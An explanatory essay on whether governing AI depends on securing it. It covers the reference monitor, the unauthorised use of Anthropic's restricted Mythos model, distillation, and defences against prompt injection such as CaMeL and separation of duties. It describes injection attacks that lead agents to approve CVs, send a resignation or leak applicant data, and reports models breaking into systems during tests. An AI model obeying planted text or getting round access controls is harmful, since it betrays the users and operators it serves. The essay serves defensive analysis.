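# Does governing an AI system depend on securing it?

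## The claim and what its words mean

People in AI security protect AI systems, and the data and computers behind them, from attackers. People in AI governance decide what a system and its operators may do, check whether they comply, and deal with violations. In many companies the two groups work in separate departments and use separate software. How far governance depends on security has practical consequences. If nobody can govern an insecure system, a company with a limited budget should spend it on security first, and a regulator who writes rules for insecure systems is wasting effort.

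In 2025 Heather Gentile, a product director at IBM, wrote in TechRadar's *Enterprises aren’t aligning AI governance and AI security. That’s a real problem*, "You cannot govern a system that is not secure." Earlier in the article, she made the milder claim that secure systems are easier to govern.

### The article and its author

Gentile wrote for companies that were adopting generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) faster than they were learning to manage it. She blamed fragmented tools, poor communication and a shortage of people who understand both AI and cybersecurity. To show why governance and security belong together, she asked readers to imagine a food manufacturer that closely monitors how its ingredients are grown, bought, stored and mixed, but leaves the factory doors unlocked and puts no tamper-proof seals on its products. She then described a manufacturer that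 locks and seals everything but takes little interest in what goes into the food. She expected readers to trust neither. She concluded that governing a system depends on securing it, and that you cannot secure a system without proper oversight.

The analogy supports a weaker claim than that. The manufacturer with the unlocked doors does govern its production, since it has rules and people who check them. But a stranger could walk in and spoil the food after the checks, and the records would then no longer describe what is in the packet. The unlocked doors are a good reason to distrust the food, but they don't show that nobody is governing the factory.

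Gentile went further when she discussed "shadow AI", her term for models that run inside an organisation without authorisation. She wrote that a single ungoverned model undermines the whole governance strategy, and recommended security products that find such models and pass them to a governance tool. But a shadow model is primarily a gap in the company's inventory, and it may be better protected against attackers than the models on the official list.

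IBM sells products for both governing and securing AI. According to IBM's staff biography *Heather Gentile*, she directs watsonx.governance for risk and compliance and sits on IBM's AI Ethics board. In a press release of 18 June, IBM (2025) announced closer integration between watsonx.governance and its security tool, Guardium AI Security. The security tool would detect new uses of AI and trigger the appropriate steps in the governance tool. Gentile's article recommends the same arrangement without naming a product. She also spoke for the integration in TechChannel's *Governance and Security Integration for Agentic AI*, and IBM has since advertised the pair in *Lead with Trust. Move Fast, Stay Secure* under the slogan "Governance + Security = AI done right". This commercial interest is a reason to want independent evidence for her claims, though it does not make them false.

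### "Cannot" and "easier"

The sentence with "cannot" is a necessity claim that an AI system can't be governed unless it is secure. One insecure system that somebody governs is enough to refute it. The sentence with "easier" is a comparative claim that, other things being equal, people have less trouble governing a more secure system. This claim can be true despite exceptions, so it could hold up well even if the necessity claim failed.

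Gentile's article gives four survey figures on AI governance, but they do not show whether it depends on security. She reported that 27% of companies were reducing bias in their AI, 37% were tracking where their data came from, 41% were making sure they could explain their models' decisions and 44% were developing ethical AI policies. The numbers come from IBM's *Data Suggests Growth in Enterprise Adoption of AI* (2024). The polling company Morning Consult ran the survey in November 2023 with 8,584 IT professionals in Asia, Europe, the Americas, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. It measured how common these practices were, but the four figures do not compare companies with secure systems to companies with insecure ones or show whether the practices worked.

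Her remaining figure on company practice, that only 24% of current generative AI projects have a component to secure them, has the same weakness. It comes from the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Securing generative AI*, which used a survey of 200 US executives that the institute and the research firm Oxford Economics conducted in the third quarter of 2023. A project can have a security component and still be insecure. And if "cannot" is literally true, the figure has the startling implication that nobody could govern at least three-quarters of those projects. Gentile did not draw that conclusion, and offered the figure as a possible result of the skills gap.

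In its newer sales material, IBM says that 97% of organisations that reported an AI-related security incident lacked proper AI access controls. This shows little without the matching share for organisations that had no incident, and it concerns incidents, not governance. A test of the comparative claim would compare more and less secure systems on how often their operators broke the rules, how soon anyone noticed, and whether anyone was held accountable. To test the necessity claim, it is enough to look for counterexamples.

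### Secure against whom

What counts as a counterexample depends on what "secure" means. Security is the protection of a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against named adversaries, judged against a stated policy. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the system's contents, integrity means that only authorized people can change them, and availability means that the system works when authorized users need it. The IBM Institute for Business Value applies the same three properties to the data in generative AI.

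The named adversaries matter as much as the properties. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, the computer security consultant James P. Anderson wrote that building a secure system begins with defining the threats it is to be secure against. The Air Force then usually cleared every user of a computer for the most secret information on it. The machine therefore needed protection only from outsiders, which locks, procedures and protected communication lines could supply. If the Air Force had opened the same machine to users without clearance, it would have become insecure without any change to its components, because most commercial systems of the day had flaws that let a user with programming access seize control.

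Security also comes in degrees. A user who can write programs has nearly all the tools for an attack, as Anderson explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), while a user who can only submit queries has far fewer. Restricting users to queries therefore reduces the danger without removing it. Gentile's phrase "a system that is not secure" suggests that a system is either secure or insecure. She does not say how much security is enough or which attackers she has in mind.

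Her own definition of AI security creates a further difficulty because it includes monitoring the behaviour of AI, which is a large part of governing it. This makes governance depend on security by definition, without showing whether a flaw that lets in a thief also stops a regulator. The narrower definition, protection against adversaries, leaves that question open.

### Governed by whom, and how

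Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI, including the means of holding people accountable. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, starts with setting rules for how people should use systems and resources, then adds enforcing those rules, settling disputes and holding people accountable for disobedience.

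Governance, on either account, comes down to four functions:

- **Setting rules** for a system and for the people who operate it.
- **Observing** whether they keep the rules.
- **Intervening** when they do not, for example by blocking an action, withdrawing a product or imposing a fine.
- **Assigning responsibility** for what happened.

Accountability, which draws on several of these, is the ability to establish whether someone kept the rules and to make them answer for a breach. Engineers sometimes use the word more narrowly. In *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson lists accountability among the aims of security and explains it as knowing who has had access to information or resources. That knowledge is only part of accountability in the broader sense, because a company may know which employee opened a file and still have no rule against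 it and nobody with the authority to act.

Much of day-to-day security relies on access control and audit logs. Access control consists of the rules and mechanisms that determine who or what may use a resource, and how. It lets people intervene in advance by refusing access. An audit log records who or what took which action, and when. It can't stop an action by itself, but it lets people observe what was done and helps them assign responsibility afterwards.

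Ball argues that governing something does not require absolute control over it, and none of the four functions requires that either. Governance often works through incentives, such as fines and liability for breaches, or legal protection and easier market access for compliance. By that standard, Gentile's one unnoticed model is a gap in a company's governance, possibly a serious one, but the rules for every other model remain in force, and people still check them. Similarly, tax authorities still govern taxation even though they miss some evaders every year.

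Ball's paper also gives a reason to doubt a strict reading of "cannot". He writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and that they will probably never perfectly solve problems such as security against adversarial attacks. He argues that this is a reason advanced AI needs a new kind of governance. By his account, governance that had to wait for complete security would probably never begin. Anyone who defends the necessity claim therefore has to mean something less than complete security, and should say how much security governance requires.

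A system can also have several governors with different powers. Suppose a company keeps an audit log that no outsider can get into but that its own administrators can rewrite. The log is secure against thieves, and the company's managers may govern their staff with it quite well, at least if they trust the administrators. But it proves little to a regulator who suspects the company itself, because the company owns the log. To say whether a real system is secure or governed, we therefore have to specify whom it is secure against and who governs it.

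### The reference monitor

The best argument for Gentile's "cannot" is half a century older than her article. The Air Force wanted to process secret and unclassified information on one computer for users with different clearances, some of whom could write and run their own programs. The danger was that an authorized user might be malicious.

Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. It looks up what the user running the program may do in a list of permissions, and allows the attempt only if the list permits it. He pictured the list as a grid, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell holds the permitted kinds of use, such as reading, writing or executing, and an empty cell means no access.

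Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, it must operate on every attempt, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If a user can alter the mechanism, its decisions are worthless. If some program can go round it, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same conditions. The demand for smallness is about knowledge. A huge mechanism may happen to work, but nobody can show that it does. Testing by friendly attackers does not fill the gap, he pointed out, because when such a team fails to break in, the state of the system's security is simply unknown. (No team that he knew of had yet failed.)

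He applied the conditions to a commercial machine, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which amounts to a crude reference monitor. But to read or write data, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the hardware did not check every attempt at access. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis, and several teams had already broken through it.

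The argument applies to governance with little adjustment. Suppose a company allows only its payroll staff to ask an AI system about salaries, and enforces the rule only through a check in the software. If another employee can edit the list of permitted staff, or reach the salary file by a route that avoids the check, the rule is written down but not enforced. If nobody can verify the check, the company does not know whether the rule is enforced. AI systems add other ways around the check, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the system reads and the system follows it as an instruction. Records must be secured too, because an intruder who can edit the audit log can give investigators a false history. The word "cannot" is accurate for a rule enforced only by a software check, because an adversary who defeats the check also defeats the rule.

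### Governing from outside the machine

The reference monitor controls only what a program may access. Anderson was careful about this limit and assumed that the system has identified its users correctly, that physical measures protect the machine and its storage, and that the communication lines between users and machine are secure. The monitor also doesn't determine whether the rules are sensible, whether people with permission use their access responsibly, or what happens to someone who breaks a rule.

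Most legal governance doesn't depend on a tamper-proof mechanism in anybody's computer. A court can order a company to pay for the harm its system caused, a regulator can fine it, and an employer can dismiss an engineer who ignored instructions. Sometimes the offence is the failure to secure the system. Ball's own proposal relies on incentives. Private bodies authorised by government would certify AI developers who choose to take part and who meet a heightened standard of care. Developers would comply because certification would protect them from tort liability, meaning lawsuits for harm, when customers misuse their models.

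A legislature can set rules for an insecure system and a court can assign responsibility for it, so governing a system does not always depend on securing it. But comparison with the reference monitor shows weaknesses in governance from outside the system. Sanctions come late, and a fine does not retrieve a copied file. Sanctions also depend on somebody discovering the violation. Evidence can come from many places, including victims' complaints, employees and stolen data offered for sale. Where the system's own log is the only evidence, Anderson's conditions apply again, and enforcement depends on auditability, the property of leaving enough trustworthy evidence for accountability to be possible.

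Reuel and colleagues take a position closer to Gentile's comparative claim, but state it more carefully. They write that better security can strengthen many governance actions because it reduces the risk that someone will subvert regulatory requirements. In their example, security measures that keep the personal data in a training set confidential help the developer comply with data protection law. Because their claim is about risk, it allows for cases where nobody attacks a badly secured system, or where the operator of a well secured one breaks the law.

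They also treat security as one of six capacities that matter for governance. The others are assessing systems, giving outsiders access to them, verifying claims about them, turning goals into technical requirements, and monitoring the wider field. They point out that these capacities can conflict, since broad access to some AI systems may be incompatible with keeping them secure. They also note that developers often restrict access to their models because of security and intellectual property, which makes it harder to verify the results of an audit. A measure that helps a developer keep out thieves can therefore make it harder for an outside auditor to observe the system. So the claim that security makes governing easier has to be checked for each function and each governor before anyone can say it holds overall.

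### What security itself depends on

Gentile's converse claim, that nobody can secure a system without proper oversight, is sound at its core. A reference monitor enforces a list of permitted uses but cannot write that list. Anderson described the permitted uses as those that an external authority has authorised. If that authority grants everyone every permission, even a flawless monitor will protect nothing.

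In *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, Lampson makes the general point that each user of computers has to decide what security means to them. A defence agency will probably care most about secrecy, and a commercial firm about the integrity of its assets. A security policy describes those needs, and a system is secure if it meets the policy. There is therefore no absolute notion of a secure system, and the word "secure" has no definite meaning until someone has set a policy. Lampson compares the word with "legal", because whether an action is legal depends on the law, which differs between jurisdictions.

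IBM's own researchers, at the IBM Institute for Business Value, had advised companies to start securing AI by updating their approach to governance, risk and compliance, and then to protect the data, models and infrastructure.

This argument does not show that security requires "proper oversight". Someone who decides that nobody else may read the files on a laptop, and encrypts the disk, has set a policy and secured the files against an ordinary thief without any overseer. Security requires the rule-setting function of governance. In an organisation it usually also requires some upkeep, because people join, leave and change jobs, and Anderson expected authorisations to change frequently. The policy does not have to be ethical, since a criminal gang can also secure its servers.

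Taken literally, Gentile's two "cannot" sentences would leave a company unable to begin, since it would need security before it could govern and governance before it could secure anything. The deadlock disappears if governance is treated as several tasks. People can set rules while the system is still insecure, and they have to, because engineers need those rules to know what to protect. The engineers then build access controls and logs, which enforce some of the rules and record what happens. Observing and intervening may depend on that work heavily or hardly at all, according to how much of the evidence and how many of the remedies are inside the system.

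## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted release that relied on access control

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. The model was very good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, the programs that use such flaws to break in. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. This is a restricted release, in which a developer judges a model too dangerous for general use and admits only named users. It is a form of governance whose central rule is about who may use the model, and the developer enforces that rule mainly through access control.

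### Whom Anthropic admitted

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in testing, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training set it to work overnight and had complete exploits by morning. The same ability could help defenders repair software or attackers break into it, and Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start.

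The Next Web listed eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Seven were large technology companies, among them Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia. The others were the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Around 40 more organisations got access. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, did not, as Tech Brew reported in *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026). By late May the programme had grown to roughly 200 organisations in 15 countries, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

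Anthropic gave access to organisations, and a large company can have many individual users. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, Fortune's Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, guessed that thousands of people had access through the first 40 or so companies and thought a leak was nearly inevitable. The leak that became public came from a contractor working for Anthropic, not from one of the partners Lindner was worried about.

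### The unauthorised access

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly since the day of its announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source, along with screenshots and a live demonstration from the group. The group got in by combining information leaked from another company with the access of one member, who evaluated Anthropic's models as a contractor.

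The users reportedly built simple websites with the model and avoided cybersecurity work. Robert Hart pointed out in The Verge's *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* that they wanted to play with something new, but also knew that security work might alert Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, Bloomberg's source said the group could also use several other unreleased Anthropic models. The source seems to have been close to the group and had an interest in making it look harmless, so the account of what the group did with Mythos deserves some caution.

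Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg had reported. The day after Bloomberg's story, a spokesperson told CBS News that the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). The company said it had so far detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. Its statement did not establish how long the access had lasted or what the users had done with it.

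### How Anthropic found out

The Verge has published two accounts of how the breach was discovered. Hart wrote in April that a reporter, not Anthropic, had uncovered it. In June his colleague Terrence O'Brien wrote in *China may have accessed Mythos* that the group had access for two weeks before Anthropic discovered it and cut it off. Hart's account fits the dates better. Two weeks from 7 April is 21 April, the day Bloomberg published, and Anthropic first said publicly that it was investigating a report. Most likely a journalist's enquiry alerted Anthropic to the breach, and the company then closed it.

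The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Hart that Anthropic can log and track the use of its models, and so should have been able to stop unauthorised use, especially in such a small release. Hart concluded that Anthropic had not been watching closely enough.

Four months later, on 14 August, Anthropic published a Risk Report, one of its periodic assessments of the dangers of its models. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*, an article by Darth Sahara (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT, highlights two of the report's disclosures. In April, Anthropic had received a tip-off that several contractors had exploited a weakness to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had also run for about two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The month, the contractors and the two weeks all match Bloomberg's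 story, but Darth Sahara does not connect that story to the report, and they may describe separate incidents.

The other disclosure concerned the platforms where contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate the answers to give the company feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explained that a setting meant only for Anthropic's staff was active there and switched off both the filters and the logging. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges this way, none of which reached a monitoring system. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic conceded that many of the vendors could not have screened out someone seeking a chemical or biological weapon.

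If the forum's users came in by this route, Anthropic's monitors could not have noticed them. Anderson required a reference monitor to check every attempt at access, but this setting let a whole class of users bypass both the check and the record of it. The previous Risk Report, in February, had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Oversight failed before security did, because nobody had decided that the platforms needed protecting.

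The raw transcripts had survived, however. Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check all the conversations from the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 as suspicious, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Reviewers at Anthropic closely read 62 of the flagged conversations, about one in twenty, and found no clear malicious use. This is only partly reassuring, because the other flagged conversations did not get a close reading and the result also depends on how well the model picked out suspicious ones. Anthropic acknowledged that the discovery made other, unknown problems more likely.

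Anthropic could reconstruct much of what its contractors had done, but only after it had a reason to look. Even close monitoring of users' requests might not have caught the forum's members, because they deliberately asked for websites. Comparing the accounts using Mythos with the list of admitted organisations would have been more useful, because it could identify outsiders whatever they asked the model to do. In April the list had only about 50 names.

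### What Anthropic could still do

At least one group used Mythos without authorization for about two weeks. The group had access to the model but not a copy of its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so Anthropic could cut off that access. If the group had stolen a copy, its members could have kept running Mythos whatever Anthropic did.

Defenders also kept part of their head start. By Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by late May, and Mozilla patched 271 in its Firefox browser while testing the model. Those repairs are useful even though a few people without authorized access were using the same model to build websites, but they would be less useful if those people had been looking for the same flaws.

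Anthropic's newest models in June were Mythos 5, to which it also restricted access, and Fable 5, a limited version for the public. On 12 June the Trump administration directed the company to keep foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), although IBTimes UK reported that some American partners in Glasswing kept their access to the preview. The shutdown took a few hours, and it would have been impossible if customers had already downloaded the models.

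The government's order concerned only foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Anthropic complied by shutting off the models for American customers as well. A developer can switch off a model for everyone without knowing who its users are. To exclude one group, it has to identify the group's members reliably, which is a problem of access control. Weak security can therefore leave a developer able to intervene only by cutting off many users who have broken no rule.

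More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives argued in a letter to the administration that the shutdown deprived defenders of good tools. They also said Mythos was "not uniquely good at these tasks", since many of the signatories used other models for similar work. If they are right, the restricted release had improved safety less than Anthropic supposed, because attackers could use those other models too. The day before the order, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours during authorised tests. This is good evidence that Mythos was dangerous, but without the same tests on rival models, it doesn't contradict the letter.

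People close to the decision disagree about why the government acted. A source told Semafor's Reed Albergotti that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos (*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that he said Anthropic had refused to fix. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their discussions. The forecasting service FutureSearch put the probability of meaningful China-linked access at about 20%, and thought the suspicion might concern SK Telecom, a South Korean company that Anthropic had admitted to Glasswing. If so, the access controls had worked as intended, and better security would not have helped because the government objected to Anthropic's choice of partners.

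A developer that hosts its own model can also trace how people use it. The case studies in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describe malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic passed information to the authorities where it thought this appropriate. It can also search its stored transcripts in bulk, as it did for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) after Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. The case studies include only the misuse that Anthropic noticed, so readers can't tell from them how much it missed.

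Responsibility for the April breach is harder for outsiders to assign. For security reasons, Bloomberg didn't name the company that had given the group's member access, so the public can't easily find out whether anyone there was held responsible. Anthropic wrote the rule, enforced it and holds the records. It could use those records to discipline a contractor, but outsiders judging Anthropic's own conduct have to rely on journalists and on what Anthropic chooses to publish.

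### Distillation

Albergotti also mentioned that an intruder could do lasting damage without stealing the weights, by using distillation. This means training a "student" model on a stronger model's outputs so that it learns to behave similarly. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but the terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Anthropic also prohibits access to its products from within China. Like the Glasswing list, these rules depend on the company knowing who is behind an account.

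On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is a standard technique, but that does not answer the complaint about contract terms, which a common practice can still breach.

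Access control is a weaker protection against distillation than it was for Mythos. The forum's users had no permission to use the model, whereas a customer who distils a public model may have a valid account and ask ordinary questions. The violation happens later, when somebody trains another model on the answers, and the developer cannot see that happen. It can check its logs for suspicious volumes or patterns of requests and close the accounts responsible, but the answers have already left its computers. Anthropic could quickly withdraw Mythos from everyone, but that would not affect a student model already running in another company's data centre.

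Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official's view is right, better control of accounts would do a great deal to preserve the American lead. On the other view, Chinese models would keep catching up by other means even if American developers enforced their terms perfectly.

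## AI agents that can be misled by planted text: limiting what they may do

The forum members who used Mythos had no permission to, but an AI agent can do harm even when all its users have permission. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email or a payment service. Agents read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, who can plant text that the agent obeys as an instruction. Nobody knows how to prevent this attack, called prompt injection, completely, so agents are a hard case for the claim that nobody can govern an insecure system.

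### Why language models confuse data with instructions

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article describes a recruiter's program that asks a language model whether each CV meets the requirements for a job. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may follow the hidden sentence as an instruction.

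Older software had a similar flaw. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a box on a web page, and a badly written site passes them to its database, which runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never treats it as one. A language model has no such separation. It receives the instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, and predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers can mark which part is the CV and train the model to prioritise the recruiter's instructions. Both make the attack less likely to work, but the model learns only a tendency to prioritise those instructions, and some unforeseen wording may overcome it.

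An agent misled by planted text can take harmful actions as well as give bad answers. In a demonstration from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), an attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

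Ordinary access control would not have prevented this, because the agent was allowed to read and send the user's email. Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable".

### The prospects of a complete fix

David C thought there was a good chance that people would never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they had fixed SQL injection. He advised organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and not to use a language model where they could not tolerate the remaining risk. Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams against people. The company was more hopeful about reducing the risk, and had trained a model to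 invent new attacks and was training its agent to resist the ones that worked.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that the most effective attacks had come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. Filters that scan incoming text usually miss such attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie. By March 2026, OpenAI was therefore putting more emphasis on designing agents to limit the damage a successful attack could do.

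Later statements from the industry are no more optimistic. In June, Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). On 2 December, Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, quoted Mick McNeil, the chief of Deliverance AI: "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection." Training agents on more attacks is not a reliable remedy either. In November, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reported that it had left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may consist mostly of one attack repeated.

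The best models resist most attempts. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 leading models with 272,000 attacks, in which every model complied with some attacks, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure is lower because real attempts are not independent, and a model that resists one attack will probably resist close copies of it, but it is still much higher than 0.5%.

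### The problem for "cannot"

If nobody can govern an insecure system, then nobody can govern an agent that reads strangers' text, because every such agent has a flaw that attackers can exploit and nobody can fully remove. This would include an agent that only sorts a company's email. Gentile presumably would not accept this conclusion, since she has promoted IBM's products for governing agents.

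Companies have long had a similar problem with employees. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who is allowed to give out refunds and gift cards. The employer sets rules for when to give them, but expects some customers to lie, so it also uses software to limit how much the worker can refund. The worker can still be fooled, but we wouldn't normally say that the employer can't govern its staff, because it controls what they are permitted to do and accepts that their judgement will sometimes fail.

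### Governing permissions instead of judgement

The same approach to agents relies on a few old ideas from security and accounting. Least privilege means giving a user or program only the permissions its task needs, so an agent that summarises emails should not be able to send them. David C relays a stricter version, in which a model that reads text from someone should have its privileges reduced to that person's. Separation of duties means nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive action. A company can also require human approval for consequential actions, such as large payments.

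Software outside the model has to enforce these restrictions, the way Anderson's reference monitor checked every attempt at access, because telling the model to respect them is not enough. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) instructed three commercial models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then asked each to judge 150 cases five times. Together, the models allowed 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations. One model treated the request to execute a command as approval in itself. Even with randomness set to the minimum, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

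Someone who has to approve every email and payment an agent proposes may start approving them without reading, which security researchers call user fatigue. An attacker can also mislead the person along with the agent. Human approval is therefore more useful for a few important actions than as a general safeguard.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts and leaders, who ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among priorities for AI security. The report places these frameworks under the theme of "governing agentic AI", so it treats the same engineering as both security and governance.

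### CaMeL

CaMeL (short for CApabilities for MachinE Learning) is a design that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025. Simon Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first credible defence he had seen that did not simply add more AI. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request in three steps:

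1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and returns an address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from, so it can tell that the address came from an email that a stranger may have written. If the address is not one the user trusts, the interpreter can ask the user before sending anything.

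Text planted in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the email. The text can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. A similar two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023 had this weakness. CaMeL's interpreter counters it by checking the address against a policy before sending the message.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the planted attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. According to figures that *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) takes from earlier work, one of 963 attacks succeeded when CaMeL used OpenAI's o4-mini model, and none succeeded when it used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With o4-mini, the agent completed 62.5% to 81.4% of its tasks, depending on the area. With Gemini, it completed about half of the office, banking and messaging tasks but only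 1.4% of the travel tasks.

Much of CaMeL's loss of usefulness comes from its policy checks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) re-ran CaMeL without them, and 138 of 141 attacks of one kind succeeded against one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, for the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. The extra tokens increase bills and waiting times. Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

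CaMeL cannot help much when the user tells the agent to follow a document's instructions. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and do exactly what it says. In the re-run without policy checks, the privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool the file's instructions required, so whoever wrote the file controlled the agent.

Protection that works for one agent may also fail when several work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used CaMeL to protect each of three agents: one that read a database of job applicants, one that sent messages, and one that coordinated them. They planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator treated it as untrusted data, but the coordinator then included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the coordinator as its user, so it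 followed the instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their tests, 0.0% of attacks succeeded with this change, compared with 0.2% when the agents were only protected individually and 12.9% when they had no protection.

### Separation of duties in practice

Jing tested a different arrangement, with four roles around an agent that can run commands on a computer. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a human. An executor carries out only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the records later. Jing assumed that an attacker fully controlled what the agent proposed, so the design does not depend on the agent's judgement.

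The main test used 117 attacks that disguised a dangerous command, for example by writing a file's location in an unusual way. Jing also gave the system 54 ordinary tasks to see how often it obstructed legitimate work.

| Arrangement | Disguised attacks allowed | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 0% |
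| Full architecture with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox is a part of the operating system that confines a program, here by restricting which files it can change. This one stopped most of the attacks that got past the gate. It also caused all six refusals of ordinary tasks, because it blocked work in some places that the gate allowed.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 usable cases (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, since the simulation predicted 3.0% for those 66 cases and predicted that different attacks would have an effect. The experiment is good evidence that outside checks greatly reduce the danger, but the percentage could easily differ on another computer.

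The checks caused little delay, taking about 4 to 6 milliseconds when the system's log was empty. With 50,000 entries in the log, the slowest kind of search took 676 milliseconds, which Jing later reduced to 228. Waiting for a person's approval can take far longer. If nobody answers a request within a fixed time, the system treats it as refused.

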